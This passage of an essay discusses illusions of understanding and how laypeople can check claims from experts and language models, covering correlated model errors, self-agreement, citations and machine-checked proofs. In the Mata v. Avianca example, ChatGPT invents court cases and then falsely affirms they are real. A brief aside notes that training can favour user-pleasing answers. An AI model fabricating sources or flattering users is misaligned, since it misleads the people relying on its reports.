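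In a second experiment, with 327 people, some participants copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, but only about half as much as the ratings of people who gave explanations. In a third experiment, with 264 people, explaining a device could lower people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated topics, such as snow or trade with China.

Part of the fall in people's ratings of their own understanding may come from being asked the same question twice. They may think more carefully the second time, or take the repetition as a hint that they had exaggerated. The rest could occur because failing to explain one thing makes people doubt their understanding of others. Or people may have no special illusion about explanations, only a general overconfidence that any failure reduces. However, explaining how to bake chocolate chip cookies does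 not make people think they know less about it, which counts against this last idea. Meyers and colleagues suggest testing this by including both procedures and devices in one experiment.

Comparing two ratings shows only that people changed their minds about themselves, not that the second rating was accurate. Checking its accuracy requires testing what those people can do.

### Scientists and their tools

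In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued in *Nature* that artificial intelligence could spread such illusions through science. A researcher might overestimate how deeply she understands a phenomenon because a tool predicts it or summarises the literature on it. She might also believe she is considering every promising hypothesis when she is considering only those the tool can test, or assume that the tool's output reflects no particular point of view. Scientists could then produce more results while understanding less. Messeri and Crockett based this warning on earlier research about people and did not measure what had happened to scientists.

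Long before language models, Ylikoski gave reasons to think that scientists were vulnerable to illusions of understanding. Journals have detailed rules for reporting data and methods but hardly any for presenting explanations, which authors often leave vague in the discussion section. Scientists also have no expert answer to compare their own with, and colleagues whose work they cannot judge hold much of their field's understanding. Language models add to this last difficulty. The 2026 essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI about, and predicts that the illusion will grow as access gets easier.

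Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, doubts that scientists generally suffer from these illusions, since every explanation leaves something out and a scientist who treats hers as provisional is under no illusion about that. He recommends writing down predictions before collecting data and stating theories as formal models, because both can expose gaps. His distinction between incomplete and illusory understanding is useful. But many people accept in general that their explanations are incomplete without suspecting the particular gap that matters, which is why those two practices are needed.

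### Learning from a model's explanation

Experiments on learning with language models have had mixed results, though several found gains. *The calculator analogy* reviews four large meta-analyses from 2025. In all four, using language models was associated with moderate to large improvements in achievement and knowledge acquisition. In one, the effects on learners' autonomy were smaller and more fragile.

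*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined only randomised trials. In 12 studies with 955 participants, students who used language models as personalised learning aids scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on theoretical knowledge than the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.94). If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with a model would outscore about 70% of those without one. But results varied so much between studies that a new study's result could plausibly fall anywhere from a large loss (−0.81) to a very large gain (1.88), and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

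In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people read human-written summaries of research and also used a system that generated summaries and answered their questions. They understood more with the interactive system. People who asked more questions did not gain detectably more, so the conversation may not have caused the improvement. The generated summaries were also shorter, averaging 285 words compared with 398, which alone could have made them easier to understand.

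Comparisons with web search look less favourable for language models. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025) examined essays that students wrote after learning about an unfamiliar topic, either with a language model or by searching the web. The two sets differed significantly only in accuracy. The paper also describes a larger study by Melumad and Yun (2025), in which people who used a model showed less depth than those who searched.

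One reason could be that searching makes people do some of the work themselves. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* points out that someone searching the web has to choose keywords, open pages and compare them, while a model delivers a ready-made answer. Comparing sources is slow, but it can show a reader how the parts of a subject fit together and where accounts of it conflict. A student could also combine the two by using a model to clarify the question, then searching to check and revise the answer.

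How studying feels is sometimes a poor guide to how much a student learns. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement than before, yet did worse on a test than a group that studied in traditional ways. Feeling engaged is not quite the same as feeling that one understands, but a student who judged her studying by how engaged she felt would have chosen the worse method.

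These results are more compatible than they seem. Most of the gains are in knowledge, which a clear explanation can supply, and a student who had no tutor before may gain a great deal from one that is always available. Deep understanding is harder to supply because the student has to make the connections herself. Explanations from people raise the same problem. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that viewers of online videos easily overestimate what they have learnt, partly because they assume that following what happens on screen means understanding the mechanism behind it.

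### Testing oneself on a changed case

A person can test whether she understands an explanation by putting it away and applying it to a case it did not cover. While the text is in front of her, she may think she has made connections that she is only reading. She needs a new case because she could have memorised the original one.

Suppose a woman reads a model's explanation of the house fire and finds it perfectly clear. Without looking back at it, she considers whether the circuit's breaker, which cuts the power when the current goes above 15 amps, should have prevented the fire. If she remembers only that faulty wiring overheated, she may well say yes. If she understands how the heat depends on the current and the resistance, she can see that the breaker would not have tripped, because the heater drew only 12 amps, and that the resistance of the loose connection made this ordinary current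 dangerous.

Trying to answer a question is useful even if a reader fails. Meyers and colleagues cite research in which people often learned more from explaining a topic than from reading about it twice. One wrong answer doesn't prove that the reader understood nothing, since she may have slipped on a detail. A few varied questions are a better test than one.

Someone who tests her understanding of an explanation by making predictions from it also needs to check them against a source other than the explanation. A pupil of Priestley's could have put away his notes and used phlogiston theory to make the same predictions as Priestley. That would have shown that he understood the theory, but to find out whether it was true, he would still have had to burn something and compare the result with his prediction.

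## Checking a claim one cannot judge directly

A patient who reads that a new drug is safe for people with her heart condition can't run a trial, and she probably can't assess other people's trials. She has to rely on things she can judge, such as who makes the claim, who else agrees, and whether the cited evidence exists. Each of these checks is useful only if its result would probably be different if the claim were false.

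### Choosing between two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a layperson who hears two apparent experts contradict each other. A default right to believe what people say does not help her, because she can't believe both. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, describes two broad ways of choosing. She can assess the question herself, which is unpromising because the experts have training she lacks, or she can assess the experts. Goldman chose to assess the experts, and listed five kinds of evidence she might use:

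- the arguments each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' opinions of the two, including degrees and licences
- signs of bias or self-interest
- each expert's track record

A layperson has trouble using an expert's arguments because many of the premises are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that she can't tell whether they are true. She also can't tell how strongly they support the conclusion. But she may notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which Goldman considers some evidence of greater expertise. He warns against relying on how quickly and smoothly an expert answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can do the same. The number of answered objections is also easy to inflate, because a listener who can't judge the answers will count bad ones along with good ones.

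Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence of whom to trust. A layperson can use them even if she doesn't already know the right answers, because a statement that only experts can judge now can become easy for anyone to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anybody there that day will be able to see. Likewise, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can tell whether a repair has made the room cool again. Such successes are seldom lucky guesses, since there are usually many wrong options. A doctor who finds a medicine that works, for example, has chosen it from tens of thousands.

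Track records are often unavailable. A juror can't leave the court to find out how often each expert witness has been right. Evidence of bias is usually easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may exist because companies test more promising drugs. Still, a reader who learns that a drug company paid for a study should be less impressed by a favourable result.

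### The same evidence about a language model

Goldman's five kinds of evidence are not equally useful when the source is a language model. Arguments are weaker evidence from a model than from a person, because a model can produce a smooth answer to almost any objection within seconds, and can do the same for the other side if asked. The patient can still check any premise she understands, but she can infer little about whether the model is right from the way it argues.

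A model's test scores are roughly equivalent to a person's degrees and licences. A medical degree shows that examiners found a person competent across a connected body of knowledge, while a model's score on one test may be weak evidence about its answers to other questions. The score also depends on who marks the test. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined what happens when one model marks the answers of others. Each marker overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. It underestimated stronger models because it gave them no credit for correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

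A model has no financial stake in its answers, but training can favour answers that please users. Its developer has products to sell, so the developer's own accuracy figures deserve some of the caution that Goldman recommends for company-sponsored drug trials.

Track records remain the best evidence, and in one respect a model's is easier to get than a human expert's. A user can test a model on hundreds of questions with known answers in an afternoon, which few human experts would agree to. But most people will not do this, because it is much easier to ask a second chatbot and compare the answers.

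### When agreement adds evidence

Suppose a patient has a yes-or-no question and starts with even odds. She consults a source that is right 80% of the time, and it answers yes. Her odds become 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. If a second source, equally reliable and independent of the first, also answers yes, that multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second source copies the first, it would have answered yes whether or not yes was correct, so the probability stays at 80%.

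Goldman derives the general condition. If a source X has already said yes, agreement from another source Y adds evidence only if

P(Y says yes | X says yes, and yes is true) > P(Y says yes | X says yes, and yes is false).

His clearest example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's word, even though each is as reliable as he is. Someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time also adds nothing, if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

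Many sources are partly independent. Suppose the patient's second source copies the first on half of the questions, chosen at random, and works out its own answer on the rest. If the first source is right, the second agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the first is wrong, the second agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Agreement therefore multiplies her odds that the first source is right by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, raising them from 4 to 6 and the probability from 80% to about 86%.

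A second source can be useful even if it knows what the first one thinks. Goldman describes someone who hears an expert's reasons, looks for objections the expert never considered, and agrees only after answering them. She might have caught a mistake, so her agreement is some evidence that the expert is right.

Agreement between independent sources is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two independent sources each give the right year for a bridge 80% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over the same ten wrong years. Both will be right 64% of the time, and they will give the same wrong year only 0.4% of the time, so a year they agree on is right more than 99% of the time. But if one wrong year is so tempting that every mistaken source gives it, they will share an error 4% of the time, and a year they agree on will be right only 94% of the time.

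### Asking the same model again

A model picks its words partly by chance, so a user who asks it the same question five times may get five slightly different answers. Conflicting answers are a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all five answers came from the same set of learnt probabilities. For some trivia questions, Fu and colleagues' model gave nearly the same wrong answer 16 times.

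Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well a model's agreement with itself predicts whether its most common answer is correct. The rank correlations were between 0.20 and 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so self-agreement is some evidence of truth. It was least useful for the most consistent of the leading models, which was overconfident without being more accurate. This makes sense, because a model that nearly always agrees with itself also does so when it is wrong.

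In an experiment in *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), asking a model to judge its own answers worked no better than taking its most common answer. A large open model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and Liu compared several ways of choosing among them. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the most common answer was right 11 times, while the solution that one model scored highest was right 9 times. Liu concludes from such results that a model cannot judge its own work. That may be too general a conclusion to draw from one independent researcher's study, but the results are a good reason not to treat a model's judgment of its own answers as a check.

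In 2023, two New York lawyers representing a passenger who was suing an airline, in *Mata v. Avianca*, filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were. Like Roxanne with her fuel gauge, he had checked a source against itself. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

### Asking a different model

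Another model may make different mistakes. When Liu used several models from different developers to choose among the same 12 solutions, their choices were right on 17 of the 30 competition problems, compared with 11 for the original model's most common answer. On 198 difficult science questions, however, the gain was under three percentage points and could have been due to chance.

The gain depends on how much the models' errors overlap, and they overlap a good deal. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models in pairs on one set of multiple-choice questions. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, as did more accurate models, even from different companies.

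Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied more recent models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, to pick the better of two responses to a request. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same items. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

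*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

The formula measures how much independent information a group provides, not how accurate its majority vote will be. In this test, the majority was right 93% of the time, while the three models averaged 92%. In another test, about the safety of responses, the majority was right 68% of the time and the average was 71%, so voting slightly lowered accuracy.

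Using models from different companies hardly made their errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, but this was partly because the small models were less capable. They were right only about two-thirds of the time.

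Liu gives a formula that shows how much a correlation can matter. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. If they were independent, they would all be wrong on 0.2³, or 0.8%, of questions. Under Liu's assumptions, the figure is instead

0.2 × (1.2/2) × (2.2/3) = 0.088, or 8.8%.

The three factors are the chance that one model errs, the chance that a second errs given that the first did, and the chance that the third errs given that the first two did. They rise from 20% to 60% to 73%, because a question that one model gets wrong is probably hard. The user won't notice the error if all three models also give the same wrong answer. In Liu's tests, that never happened on the competition problems, where the wrong answers varied, but it happened on 14% of the questions in a broad multiple-choice test with up to ten options.

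These figures depend on the answer key being right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 questions in a set of more than 12,000. On one of these, all 37 chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six more, 36 of them did. The paper attributes this kind of agreement to flaws in the test. If the key is wrong, models that agree on the right answer appear to share an error. Errors in the key matter more when the models are very accurate, because the models make fewer real errors. They may explain part of the high correlation among the best models, though probably not all of it.

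Models can also agree with one another and disagree with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed what had gone wrong for students in 100 items from mathematics tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.78 with one another, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with a consensus of human reviewers. The reviewers may have made mistakes too, but someone who saw only that the models agreed would not have known that the reviewers often disagreed with them.

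A user who wants a more independent second opinion could look for models that write differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimates how different 38 models are by compressing their answers to the same open-ended requests. If two models' answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately, they share patterns of wording. The most different pairs of models still shared more errors than chance would explain, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

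A second model's agreement is therefore some evidence for a claim, but usually much weaker evidence than an independent expert's agreement. Its disagreement is more informative. If two models that tend to make the same mistakes give different dates for a bridge, at least one is wrong, and the user has learned this in a minute.

### Following a citation

Citations let a person check a model's claim without relying on another model, because they point to something the person can read. But a citation supports a claim only when someone follows it. In Ding and colleagues' 2024 experiment, people trusted cited answers slightly more but mostly didn't look at the citations. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* could have discovered that they were citing fake decisions by looking them up in a legal database.

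A missing source is the easiest fault to find. It takes longer to discover that a real source doesn't support the claim, because someone has to read the relevant passage. It takes longer still to discover that a source states the claim but has no good basis for it. For example, a tourist website may give an opening date that its owner copied from another website or a chatbot. If a model cites five such pages, they aren't independent evidence for the date, and the reader still has to find its original source.

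Checking a sample of citations can show whether a document is generally careful. Suppose ten of a report's 40 citations don't support the claims beside them. A reader who checks ten at random has only about a 4% chance of missing all the bad ones. If only two are bad, she has a 56% chance of missing both. So a clean sample is good evidence that the report isn't full of bad citations, but weak evidence about any single one. If her decision depends on one claim, she should open the source for that claim, even if the sample was clean.

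Checking a citation does not always require expertise. The patient may not be able to judge a drug trial's statistics, but she can see whether the trial exists, whether it tested this drug, whether it included anyone with her heart condition, and who paid for it. Goldman would call these *exoteric* matters, meaning that a layperson can judge them, and a false claim will often fail on one of them.

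### A certificate for recommendations

Some advice can't be checked against a source or an agreed right answer, such as what a model might tell a student who asks whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing such advice by seeing how far the question can be changed before the model changes its recommendation. They call the result a "reliance certificate". They use "warrant" in a special sense, to mean the range of circumstances over which a recommendation has support. The idea partly follows Sosa's notion of safety.

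The certificate has four tiers of tests, numbered from 0, and a recommendation's rating depends on the first tier it fails.

| Tier | Change to the question | Rating if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the model answers it ten more times | No warrant |
| 1 | The same decision put differently, for example with the options reversed or "worse" instead of "better" | No warrant |
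| 2 | A narrower case, such as engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| 3 | A broader or related case, such as high-school students | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that passes every test gets "strong warrant". When it fails, the tier is still useful. For example, if the laptop wins in general but loses for art students, the student knows to say what she is studying.

Vardi and Sedoc tried this on seven models with 100 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations were rated strong on 36 questions and as having no warrant on 25. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 15 and 81. The ratings often differed from the models' stated confidence. When asked whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat one, two models reported 100% confidence but failed both tier 0 and tier 1.

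To test whether the ratings were meaningful, the researchers asked 63 people the same questions. People agreed with one another more on questions where a model's recommendation had a higher rating. This held for all seven models, with rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of them, but the link for Llama 3.1 8B was weak enough that it could be chance. In a separate test, specialists wrote or reviewed 40 questions, each with an expected rating. The models' average ratings generally rose in the expected order, but matched the specialists' exact rating only 30% to 60% of the time.

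These results show that the certificate captures something about how one-sided a question is, but not that stable recommendations are right. Agreement among people does not prove that either. People were almost evenly split on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, yet both Claude models tested earned a strong rating on the question. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn strong warrant for every recommendation.

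Rewording a question may not expose a false factual claim, because a model can give the same wrong answer each time. If thousands of web pages gave a false date for a bridge, a model that learnt the date from them would repeat it however the user phrased her question. Suppose a model's answers stay the same under rewording 90% of the time when they are true and 50% of the time when they are false. If 70% of its answers are true overall, an answer that stays the same has an 81% chance of being true, which is only mildly reassuring, but the chance falls to 32% if the answer changes, which is a strong warning.

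### Proofs that a machine has checked

A valid proof from true premises guarantees its conclusion, so a reader who can check the premises and every step doesn't have to trust anyone. But some proofs are too long for a person to read. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, which a computer checked.

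The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense, because no mathematician could survey all of it. People who accepted the theorem were partly relying on evidence that a machine had worked properly, as a scientist relies on an instrument. Tymoczko imagined a community on Mars with a brilliant mathematician called Simon, who at first publishes ordinary proofs. Later Simon says that a proof is too long to write out but that he has checked it himself, and his colleagues start to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought the appeal to a computer had the same form, although there may be better reasons to trust a computer than to trust Simon.

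Accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem requires some trust in a machine. But long proofs checked by hand require trust too, because each reader relies on her own memory and usually on colleagues who checked other parts. It is more useful to ask how much one has to trust, and what would expose a mistake. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version of the proof in which a general-purpose program checked every logical step, including the parts that people had originally done by hand.

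Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A person or a model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program checks whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on how persuasive the author is or whether she understood what she was writing. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model, many of them with Lean proofs. The usual concern that a model's writing may be fluent but wrong doesn't apply to the steps Lean has checked.

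A proof checker certifies that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, provided that the checker's core is sound and the author has not added an unjustified axiom. It cannot certify that the statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, dividing by zero gives zero by convention, so "1/0 = 0" is a correct theorem that would mislead anyone who read it as ordinary arithmetic. An author can also set conditions that nothing satisfies. For instance, an author can easily prove that every odd number divisible by four is greater than a million, because there are no such numbers.

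A formal proof therefore leaves much less to read, but someone still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the English claim. The statement and definitions may take up a page when the proof takes up hundreds, but reading them requires knowledge of both Lean and the subject. Most people will have to trust somebody who has made the comparison, so they still have to choose an expert. If a manuscript has no formal proof, they also depend on mathematicians having checked the argument itself.

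### The Harbour Bridge again

A proof checker cannot verify when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, so a woman who has read on her screen that it opened in March 1932 has to check the date by other methods. A good way to compare them is to ask whether each would have revealed the error if the bridge had opened in April.

| Check | Rough cost | If the bridge had really opened in April |
|---|---|---|
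| Ask the model again in other words | A minute | She would find out only if the model's answers varied |
| Ask a second model | A minute | She would find out unless both had learnt the same error |
| Open the page the model cites | A few minutes | She would find out unless the page repeated the error |
| Test the model on 50 similar dates | An afternoon or more | She would not find out, but she would know how often such errors occur |
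| Ask a historian of the city | An email and a wait | She would probably find out |
| Find a newspaper from that week | An hour, or a day if she has to visit a library | She would almost certainly find out |

For such a famous date, the two easiest checks will almost certainly agree with the original answer, mainly because both models were trained on many of the same pages. Their agreement adds little support to an answer that was already likely to be right. Opening the cited page takes a few minutes but is a better use of her time. If she finds a photograph of the opening ceremony's programme, she has something another person can look at too.

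Her best check is a newspaper report of the bridge's opening itself, preferably by someone who was there. A report from February that the bridge *will* open in March shows only what the organisers planned. Once she has read a report of the opening, she will have the same grounds as the woman who read the newspaper in the first place, and will no longer need the model.

The model's first answer is good enough if she wants the date for a pub quiz, but she should spend the hour checking it if she is ordering a bronze plaque.
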